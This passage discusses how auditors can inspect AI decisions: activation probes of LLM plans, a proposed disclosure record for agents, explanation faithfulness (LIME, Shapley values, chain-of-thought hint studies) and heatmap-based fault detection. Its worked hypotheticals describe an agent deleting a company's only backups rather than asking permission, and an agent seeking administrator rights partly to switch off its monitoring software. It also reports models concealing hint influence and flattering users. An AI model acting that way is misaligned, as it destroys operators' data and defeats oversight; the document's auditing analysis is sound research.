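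Language models are harder to read. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a 32-billion-weight coding model programs to write, each with two to four sub-tasks. They recorded the output of 122 attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. They fed this output into a second run of the same model and prompted it to name the operation under way. When they used output from three tokens (words or word fragments) before the code for a sub-task began, the answer matched that code in at least 90% of cases. When they inserted the same output into the model as it completed an unfinished program in another programming language, it usually wrote the same operation in that language. The scores are somewhat generous because the language model that judged the matches gave credit for partial ones.

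The prompts in this experiment listed the sub-tasks, so the coding model had to keep track of which came next but did not have to choose between alternatives. An auditor could use the method to learn what an agent is about to do, but not which options it rejected. She is also unlikely to find the subgoal in a single place. When the researchers cut the 122 heads off from the task, the model could still do most of the sub-tasks, and its performance dropped sharply only when they cut off 250. They propose that the model frequently works out its subgoal again from the task and the text so far, rather than storing it.

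A plan that researchers can read may also have no effect on what the model does. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked models to finish rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, probes at the end of the first line could predict the rhyme that would end the second. When they swapped in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme at that point, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two relied on the rhyme word itself throughout.

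Other studies differ on how much such readings matter. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested whether models that write "an" are already preparing for a particular noun, such as "accountant". In Qwen-3 models, the internal features for the planned word influenced the choice of article, though the smaller models seldom had such features. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), by contrast, researchers could predict fairly well from a model's activations how settled its next action was, but their attempts to steer it towards a particular action succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than random changes did. The paper warns that this does not prove the activations irrelevant, because other interventions might have worked.

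No one can read a model's plans very far ahead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on a model that was navigating a grid. The probes predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time but its next five moves only 7% of the time. Guessing would have been right 25% and 0.1% of the time, so the probes did find some trace of a longer plan. How far ahead models plan also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models producing sentences from an artificial grammar planned mainly the next few tokens, while models finding a path through a network looked further ahead.

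### Plans in words

Language-model agents also write plans, task lists and instructions to other agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) describes systems in which the language model controls the whole task through its own reasoning. In other systems, a separate controller breaks the task into subtasks and has language models solve them.

These plans are the obvious thing to disclose because anyone can read them. But a language model can write one plan and carry out another, unlike a classical planner, which works from its list of subgoals. Even a plan that the agent follows is usually incomplete, because a task list seldom includes the options the agent rejected.

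### A data migration

Suppose a company tells an agent to move its customer data to a new server. Finishing the migration is worth 10 points to the agent. The new server is nearly full, partly because it holds old backups, so making room becomes a subgoal. The agent can ask the storage team for more space or delete the backups. It chooses the option with the higher expected value, which is the chance of success times 10, minus points for the time and effort it takes.

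| Option | Chance of finishing | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more storage | 0.7 | 3 | 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4 |
| Delete the backups | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 |

The agent deletes the backups. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to argue that even an agent with randomly selected desires will tend towards choices that leave less to chance. The deletion fits this pattern, since asking a person for permission would leave a good deal to chance.

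An auditor who sees only the action knows which files the agent deleted and when, but not whether it mistook them for junk, followed an instruction or sacrificed them to finish the job. Osogami nevertheless argues that regulators should focus on actions, because developers know in advance which actions an agent can take and the agent can observe the ones it takes, whereas the state of a complex environment is hard to define or observe. In the simplest version of his proposal, an agent may take *T* steps in a row on its own once experience has shown that sequences of up to *T* − 1 steps carry very little risk. His concern is human extinction, where regulators cannot wait to see the outcome. For ordinary harms, though, they also need to consider the state, because deleting a backup is routine if the company has another copy but may be disastrous otherwise.

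Suppose the agent also explains that it deleted the backups to make room for the migration. The auditor now knows the subgoal and can rule out a mistake about what the files were for. The explanation is true, but it would also be true if the agent had had no alternative, so she does not learn that it could have asked.

With the full list of options, the criterion and the constraints, she can see that the calculation wrongly gives the backups no value. She can also work out that asking was the better choice if losing the backups would do more than 4.5 points of expected harm. For example, a 5% chance of a 200-point loss is an expected loss of 10 points, which lowers the value of deletion to −1.5.

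She can also test remedies before the company pays for them. If the storage team approved every request, asking would be worth 10 − 3 = 7, and the agent would still delete the backups. If nothing were subtracted for asking but the team still refused 30% of requests, asking would be worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. To prevent the deletion, the company would have to make both changes, assign a value to the backups in the agent's calculation, or forbid the agent to delete the only copy of anything. A ban seems safer than assigning a value, because it does not depend on an estimate of how likely the company is to need the backups.

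Language-model agents rarely assign numbers to their options. An auditor is more likely to find a sentence such as "deleting old files is faster than waiting for approval", which shows what the agent compared but not how close the decision was.

### A minimum disclosure record

The example suggests that a rule would have to require the fields in the table below. Each field is included because the auditor could not answer some question without it.

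| Field | Entry for the migration | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task given | Move the customer data to the new server | Did someone order the deletion, or did the agent choose it? |
| Options considered | Ask for storage; delete backups | Was a safer way available? |
| Selection criterion | Highest expected value, with no value for backups | What would the agent do in a similar case? |
| Constraints checked | Permission to delete: yes. Other copies: not checked | Did the agent break a rule, or was there no rule? |
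| Choice | Delete the backups from January to March | Does the record match the action log? |
| Delegation | None | Did another agent do part of the work? |
| Later revision | Deleted April's backups as well, because there was still too little room | Did the agent keep to its plan? |

The record needs a separate field for revisions because, as Bostrom notes, an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. A record of only the first plan would leave out April's backups.

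Ordinary software can log the task, the agent's actions and any messages to other agents, and a classical planner can also log the options, the criterion and the constraints. With a language model, the options, criterion and constraints usually have to come from the model's own text, and those entries exposed the fault in the migration. A rule should therefore require each entry to show whether it came from the software or from the model. The auditor can then test the model's entries, for instance by putting a copy of the agent in the same situation with a higher cost of deletion and checking whether its choice changes as the logged criterion implies.

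Requiring a full record of every step would be impractical for an agent that takes thousands of steps. A reasonable compromise would be to require a record only when the agent destroys something, gains access that the task did not give it, or passes work to another agent. Software could recognise many of these events from the agent's commands.

### Three hard cases

An agent can behave as if it had a subgoal that isn't represented anywhere in its text or activations. Suppose that during training, an agent often earned rewards after clearing a full disk. It may now delete old files whenever space runs low, without comparing any options. The accurate entry under "options considered" would be "none". If the law required more, a developer could have a language model make up a plausible list afterwards, which would be worse than leaving the entry blank.

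The auditor can still learn something from behaviour. Ward and colleagues give a version of their definition that requires no access to the agent's internals. If she gives the agent plenty of storage space and it stops deleting files, it was probably deleting them to make room. If it carries on, deletion looks more like a habit. They show that this version agrees with the one based on the agent's own beliefs and aims only if the agent reliably makes the best choice for itself when conditions change. An agent that runs on habit may not do that, so her result would only be suggestive.

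A subgoal can also be spread over several agents. One agent reports that the server is short of space and asks for a list of large files that nobody has opened for 90 days. A second agent draws up the list, which consists mostly of backups. A third deletes everything on it. None of them considers whether to delete the backups, and each record looks harmless on its own. The delegation field helps only if it identifies the request that each piece of work came from, so that an auditor can connect the three records. It should also contain the exact instructions each agent received. The first agent may have known not to touch the backups but failed to pass this on, and no single agent's list of options would reveal that failure.

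A subgoal with both an innocent and a harmful purpose is the most difficult case. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax. She would not donate for only one of these benefits, but on their definition she intends all three. Now suppose that an agent is deciding whether to seek administrator rights, which takes 5 points of effort. The rights are worth 4 points for the migration and another 4 because they would let the agent switch off the software that monitors it. The net value is 8 − 5 = 3, so the agent goes ahead.

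An auditor who suspects something might arrange for the migration to work without the rights. The rights are then worth 4 − 5 = −1, so the agent stops seeking them and appears to have wanted them only for the migration. Putting the monitoring software beyond an administrator's control would expose the harmful purpose. This agent would again stop, whereas one that wanted the rights only for the migration would still seek them. But the auditor would have to suspect that purpose before she could think of the test. A record with accurate numbers would give her reason to suspect it, because the migration's benefit of 4 does not justify the cost of 5. If the record just states that the agent needed the rights for the migration, she has no such discrepancy to notice.

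## Faithful explanations and merely plausible ones

If the agent seeking administrator rights records only the migration as its reason, everything in the record is true and an auditor would probably find it convincing, but it omits what she most needs to know. To judge such a record, she has to distinguish between faithfulness, plausibility, completeness and usefulness, which are easy to confuse.

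### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it states what caused the behaviour, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that confusing the two is dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. They also argue that people cannot recognise a faithful explanation by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

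An explanation is more complete the more of a decision's causes it includes. The agent's record is faithful in what it includes, but it omits some of the causes.

An explanation can help someone do a task without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because they would be less inclined to trust an answer that seemed to be based on punctuation. But the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

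Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They suggest asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or range of inputs. That question is more practical for an auditor, who usually has a specific claim to check.

### The counterfactual test

When behaviour varies from run to run, a counterfactual test has to compare rates:

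effect = rate of the behaviour with the claimed cause − rate without it

Suppose an auditor takes the agent that deleted the backups and runs it 100 times with the server nearly full and 100 times with plenty of space. If it deletes the backups in 90 of the nearly full runs but only 5 of the others, the difference of 85 percentage points strongly supports its claim that it was making room. If it still deletes them in 88 of the runs with plenty of space, lack of space was probably not the reason.

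She needs many runs because language models are somewhat erratic. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions about 1% to 5% of the time for no relevant reason, so an effect of two or three percentage points could easily be noise.

The test can also miss a real cause. If a lender refuses anyone with either a low income or a short employment history, an applicant with both would still be refused after a pay rise, even though her low income was enough on its own to justify the refusal. The auditor would have to remove each cause separately and both together.

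The test also doesn't show that an explanation is complete, because it covers only the causes somebody has named. A partial remedy is to also test what the explanation leaves out. Jacovi and Goldberg describe "erasure" tests for explanations that rank the words in a text by importance. Researchers delete the top-ranked words and expect the decision to change, then delete the lowest-ranked ones and expect it to stay the same.

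Researchers use several other measures of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results of these measures can vary between tasks and models, so how to validate an explanation remains an open problem. The counterfactual test has the advantage of checking a definite prediction about behaviour, which is what an auditor mainly cares about.

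### How LIME and Shapley values work

LIME and Shapley values are two of the best-known post-hoc methods for dividing the credit for a decision among the input features.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one applicant. LIME works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's data, with a slightly different income, loan amount and so on.
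2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Fit a simple formula to the results, in which a few features each add to or subtract from the score. Closer copies count for more.
4. Report the number by which the formula multiplies each feature. Features with large numbers count as important.

The result depends on how LIME defines "close" and on which copies it happens to generate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this sampling makes the explanation uncertain.

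In game theory, Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the features are the members, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time and recording how much each one changes the expected output. The order matters, so the method averages over every possible order. The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

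φ(*i*) = average over all orders of [*v*(*T* and *i*) − *v*(*T*)]

Here *T* is the set of features revealed before *i*, and *v*(*T*) is the expected output when only those features are known. The values assigned to all the features add up exactly to the difference being explained.

Calculating *v*(*T*), however, requires a way to handle the features that are still unknown. The interventional variant fills them in with values from the whole population, while the conditional variant uses values only from people who share the known features. This choice can determine whether an explanation mentions a feature at all.

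### Did the postcode matter?

Suppose a lender's model takes two inputs, income and postcode, each either 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 (accept) if income is 1 and 0 (refuse) otherwise, ignoring postcode. Among real applicants, postcode always equals income, and half have 1 for both. An applicant with 1 for both gets an output of 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and that difference is to be divided between the two inputs.

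| What is known about the applicant | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode is 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both are 1 | 1 | 1 |

The variants differ only in the third row. The interventional variant combines the postcode with incomes from the whole population, half of which are 0. The conditional variant uses only people whose postcode is 1, all of whom have an income of 1.

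With the interventional variant, revealing income adds 0.5 and revealing the postcode adds nothing, regardless of order, so income gets 0.5 and the postcode gets 0. With the conditional variant, whichever feature is revealed first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The interventional variant shows that changing the postcode in the application would not change the decision, which a counterfactual test would confirm. The conditional variant shows that anyone who knew an applicant's postcode could predict the decision.

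Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an abstract version of this example to argue for the interventional variant, because an explanation should not assign importance to a feature that the model does not use. That seems right if the aim is to learn how the model works. If the second feature were the applicant's sex, however, the interventional value of 0 would still be accurate, but only the conditional value of 0.25 would alert an auditor that the model treats men and women very differently in practice. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice of variant should depend on the purpose.

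Each variant also has practical problems, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. The conditional variant needs an additional model of how the features are related. The interventional variant runs the lender's model on people who do not exist, such as someone with an income of 1 and a postcode of 0. A complex model may give strange outputs for such inputs.

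Shapley values have more than two variants. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, note that people often justify Shapley values with a proof that they are the only method with certain desirable properties. They consider that proof meaningless in this setting because the variants give such different results. An explanation should at least name the variant it uses, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends.

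Even a correctly labelled value is easy to misread. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. In a plot of Shapley values for similar patients, the value for age rises as patients get older, so the doctor might conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were older. But in one of their examples, the predicted risk falls when only the patient's age increases. The values for his other features can also change with age, which the plot does not show.

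### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

A developer looking for a bug wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that the customer cannot challenge. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this difference matters because whoever produces a post-hoc explanation can influence it in several ways without saying anything false.

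One choice a bank can make when explaining a loan refusal is which method to use. When Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same decision by the same model, the methods disagreed markedly about which features mattered most. If the bank instead tells the customer what change would have got her the loan, it may have many possible explanations to choose from. For a common type of model trained on German credit data, the researchers found more than 100 for each person.

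The bank can also choose which population to compare the customer with. In a simple example with two groups, switching from one group to the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other. Finally, the bank can choose the model. In a test on diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could have quite different explanations even for the predictions they agreed on. As Günther and colleagues note, Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that such explanations can also be manipulated deliberately.

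Bordt and colleagues go further and claim that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision. As the postcode example shows, this is convincing when the question is how much each feature contributed, but it is less convincing for narrower questions. For example, whether a different postcode would change the decision has one correct answer, whichever explanation method the bank uses.

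A regulator could prescribe the explanation method and rerun it herself. She would have to specify the variant, all its settings and the comparison population, or the bank could still choose among them. She would also need permission to run the model on any input she liked, and some assurance that it was the model the bank used. The customer has none of this, so prescribing the method protects the customer only if a regulator actually does the work.

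Prescribing the method would stop the bank from choosing a method because it gives a convenient explanation, but the bank could still choose a model for which the prescribed method gives one. If two models are equally accurate, the regulator would find it hard to argue that the bank should have chosen the other.

Bordt and colleagues also point out that a regulator with this much access hardly needs the bank's explanations. She could change the postcode in thousands of applications and count how many decisions changed, or compare refusal rates for men and women. I think they are right when she already has a suspicion to test. Explanations might still help her notice something she had not thought to test, which is a separate question from whether she should believe the explanations.

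### Language models' accounts of themselves

A language model can give a written explanation of its answer without LIME or Shapley values. Its chain of thought looks like a record of how it reached the answer, and researchers have mostly tested whether that record is accurate by planting hints in questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted hints that swayed the answers of models such as GPT-3.5. The models gave reasons for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Researchers at Anthropic ran the same kind of test on newer models in 2025 and also found that the chain of thought often left out the hint.

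In their version of the test, Chua and Evans first asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer. They then asked again with a hint, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switched to D, a second language model read the chain of thought and judged whether it described the hint as an influence on the answer, rather than merely repeating the hint.

They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. The table shows how often each reasoning model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer, next to the best result for any ordinary model.

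| Hint | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Black squares mark the answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| The question comes with a long argument for the answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The reasoning models did much better, but even their best result left about a third of the influenced answers unexplained. Some of those answers may have changed by chance, but the hints caused changes much more often than chance did.

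These models are now old, and newer ones have not clearly solved the problem. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that they mentioned a hint in only 20.7% of trials. Among the models with several hundred trials, the rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no reliable difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but models given the same instruction and no hint still reported one 68.2% of the time.

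Mehta's figures are weaker evidence than Chua and Evans's. A program searched the answers for words such as "hint", and the 20.7% covers all trials, including those where the model ignored the hint and had no influence to report. Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints. Almost all said yes, so he concludes that they had deliberately kept quiet. But the question drew attention to the hint, which the model could still find in the conversation.

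### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A chain of thought compresses a huge calculation into a few sentences, so it will leave things out even if everything it includes is accurate.

The researchers began by repeating the usual experiment on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. This figure is rough because the language model that checked for mentions missed most of the ones the researchers found by hand. They then had the models answer each question many times. One model mentioned the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90% of questions, though the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference when hints were hidden in formatting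 or marked by black squares.

Zaman and Srivastava also took a chain of thought that a model had written after seeing the professor hint, but that did not mention the hint. They gave this text back to the model with the original question and no hint. The text alone made the model more likely to choose the hinted answer. The hint had therefore worked partly through the chain of thought, which was not just a justification added afterwards.

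This is a good reason not to dismiss a chain of thought because it omits something. But an auditor who wants to know whether the professor's opinion influenced the answer cannot learn that from a text that leaves it out, even if the rest is accurate. Running the model again may help her detect some influences, but she cannot tell beforehand which ones.

### Whether training can make models more faithful

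*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an early attempt to make models' explanations more faithful. The 2024 study gave models examples, trained them further and edited their activations. All three methods brought only marginal gains, which did not carry over to other tests.

Hase and Potts (2026) had more success in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* by turning the counterfactual test into a training method. The model answers a question once with a hint and once without it. A second language model reads the chain of thought from the attempt with the hint and predicts the answer given without it. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the first model rewrites its reasoning to say that the hint influenced its answer. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and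 the unfaithful ones less likely.

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman has eaten the doughnut her husband was saving for breakfast, and the user suggests that this was not morally wrong. Before training, the model agreed and gave reasons of its own. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, said that it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion, and agreed anyway. The training had made the model more open about flattering the user, but no less likely to do it. Hase and Potts were trying to change only whether a model discloses what influences it, not the influences themselves.

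On a set of logic questions, the share of hint-changed answers that the second model spotted rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The model also improved on kinds of hint that had not appeared in training, so it had learned more than a few set phrases for admitting a hint's influence.

Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". This improved predictions by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four sets of questions, predictions improved because the answers had become easier to predict, not because the reasoning revealed more. Hase and Potts saw no sign that training on hints helped with these general changes, or that training on general changes helped with hints.

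The training also helped little with hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. On a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards catching influenced answers and penalises false alarms, the score rose from 53 to 57 for these hints, compared with 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer. Good results on hints that recommend an answer should therefore give little reassurance to an auditor who wants to know whether an agent ignored a warning.

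*Why2Speak* (2026) describes an attempt to reward a model for decisions that depended on its written reasoning, but faithfulness did not measurably improve. One explanation is that the model could earn the reward by relying on the presence of reasoning, regardless of its content.

Training for other purposes may also make explanations less faithful. *RFEval* (2026) reports that rewarding models for correct answers can have this effect, since a right answer earns the reward even if the reasoning behind it is incoherent. Chua and Evans suspected that such rewards make explanations more faithful, because the reasoning models they tested had mostly been trained with them and acknowledged hints more often. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. Either way, an auditor who has tested a model's explanations should test them again after the developer trains it further.

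## Finding unknown faults in classifiers with explanations

Explanations might show an auditor a fault she had not thought to test for. She would have to notice something odd in the explanation and recognise it as a problem. Researchers have found real faults in medical and image classifiers this way, but people have done much worse in experiments with planted faults.

### A dangerous rule about asthma

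In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one set of patients it scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted factors. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.

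Another model learned rules that people could read, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to keep them out of hospital would have denied them that care. The rule would have raised the model's score on an accuracy test that used patients from the same data.

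The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that pattern, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they did not know what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, which let them simply change the weight for asthma.

Their caution looks justified. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on 9,847 of these patients, it again gave asthma patients a lower risk, but it also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) believes the old neural network had also learned the pattern for chest pain. The rule-based model had no rule about it, so nobody thought to check. Reading one model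 can therefore reveal a misleading pattern in the data, but it does not show everything another model has learned from the same data.

The asthma rule was easy to spot because it was a separate rule, and the project's doctors could explain where it came from. Caruana adds that the rule is not a fault for every purpose, since an insurer forecasting its costs would want a model that includes it. An auditor therefore has to know what a model is for, which she cannot learn from an explanation of the model.

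### Horses and source tags

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a public set of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.) One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier. Both were very accurate. The researchers made heatmaps, which colour each part of an image according to how much it contributed to the decision.

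For horse pictures, the neural network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider. Some of the older model's heatmaps were brightest in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. The researchers confirmed the fault with a counterfactual test. When they cut out the tag, the older model became much less likely to recognise the horse, while the neural network's decision hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

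This was a real discovery, but the conditions were favourable. The tag was visible, always in the same place and obviously unrelated to horses. It was also common. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, someone who looks at ten at random has an 89% chance of seeing at least one, but that chance falls to 1% if only one picture in a thousand has a tag.

### Experiments with planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested heatmaps on four kinds of fault:

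- a misleading background, with every bird in the training images against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest
- wrong labels on 10% of the training images
- random numbers in place of some of the trained weights
- images of a kind the model had not been trained on

The heatmaps highlighted the misleading background. They helped much less with wrong labels, because the heatmap for a mislabelled image looked much the same as the one from a model trained with the right label. Some methods also produced almost the same heatmap after the researchers randomised the network's upper layers.

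The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. Participants saw images, the model's predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated how likely they would be to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For the model that relied on backgrounds, the median ratings for the three methods were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said the heatmap had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rejected the models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

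This is a serious weakness for an auditor, because she most needs explanations for faults that do not yet produce visible errors. The asthma rule and the source tag, for example, both improved accuracy on the available data.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether people need to know what to look for. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a false cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the class linked to the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so whichever cue they added.

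The researchers tested heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag, that the user chooses and illustrates with examples. Training-image rankings list the training images that most influenced a decision.

The researchers compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four heatmap methods for models that estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray.

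| Heatmaps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model and an ideal heatmap showing only the cue, on images with the cue | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Faulty and normal models, on images without the cue | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Faulty and normal models, on images with the cue | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

Someone who suspects the tag can confirm it by making heatmaps of images that contain it, but this does not work for the blur. False alarms are also a risk, because a normal model's heatmap of a tagged image looks moderately like a faulty model's. Guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal heatmap for the tag but was also the most prone to false alarms. In the 2020 study, its heatmaps were among those that barely changed when the network's upper layers were random.

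Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heatmaps of images without the cue do not reveal the fault. Their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. Three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. But an auditor rarely has a normal model for comparison, and she could hardly learn that tags are the problem from a heatmap of an image without one.

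The other explanations had the same limitation. Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but the faulty model looked normal when they tested only medical concepts, such as the joints of the hand. Training-image rankings helped only if the user started from an image with the cue and noticed that the top-ranked images had it too.

Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same scale from 1 to 5. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues. These were the median ratings:

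| Participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training-image rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation were less keen on the faulty model than those who saw only predictions, but no explanation method led them to clearly reject it. Only the group given both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the model. About a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, so professional auditors might do better, but they would still need to choose the right concept or image.

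### When even an ideal heatmap does not help

Perhaps people would find more faults if the heatmaps were better. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested this with people who had machine-learning experience. One model detected buses and trains. The other was meant to do the same but had learned from wrongly labelled images to detect cars, vans and lorries. Participants judged which model was more likely to be right about each image. Some saw ordinary heatmaps, and others saw artificial ones that followed simple rules and made the answer almost obvious.

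Participants without heatmaps chose correctly 67.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for those who had the ideal heatmaps throughout. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's decision. Their accuracy was 56.9% without heatmaps and 68.1% with the ideal ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the margins of error were around 10 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

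Im and colleagues report that explanations helped people describe the models, but only the ideal heatmaps did so, and only in the first task. In that task, 41.7% of participants with ideal heatmaps mentioned that one model wrongly reacted to cars, compared with 16.7% of those without heatmaps and 12.5% of those with ordinary ones. In the blurring task, heatmaps seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern: when images without a bus or train were blurred, the model still judged that they contained neither. Without heatmaps, 83.3% of participants mentioned this, compared with 33.3% with ideal heatmaps and 12.5% with ordinary ones. The groups may have been very small, since 16.7% and 83.3% match one and five people out of six.

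Other experiments suggest that explanations can do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation at all. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe an experiment on matching academic papers with reviewers, in which most participants found the highlighted text helpful but made worse decisions with it. They also found that three popular explanation methods did not improve professional fraud analysts' decisions. Deciding whether a payment is fraudulent is a different task from finding a fault in the model, so this is only indirect evidence about auditors.

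### Searching systematically

Examining every explanation can make finding faults depend less on luck. Lapuschkin and colleagues had software make a heatmap for every image in a class and group similar heatmaps, so that a person only had to inspect the groups. For the older model's horse pictures, the software found four groups: horses and riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on portrait-format pictures, and tags on landscape-format pictures.

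The search also found a fault in the neural network, which had seemed to work properly on the horse pictures. The network needed square images, so the researchers' software filled in the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this.

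Newer projects automate more of the work. *DEXTER* (2025) describes in words what a classifier relies on, and found that none of the five most important features for "dog sled" included a sled. The AI agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) proposes possible biases in a classifier and runs experiments to test them, though its instructions suggest broad categories to consider, including lighting, setting and demographic differences.

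An automated search can also do without explanations. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, examine models that rank images by how well they match a word. One AI model writes a caption for every image, and another lists the things the captions mention. The software then calculates, for each thing:

excess = share of top-ranked images that contain it − share of all images that contain it

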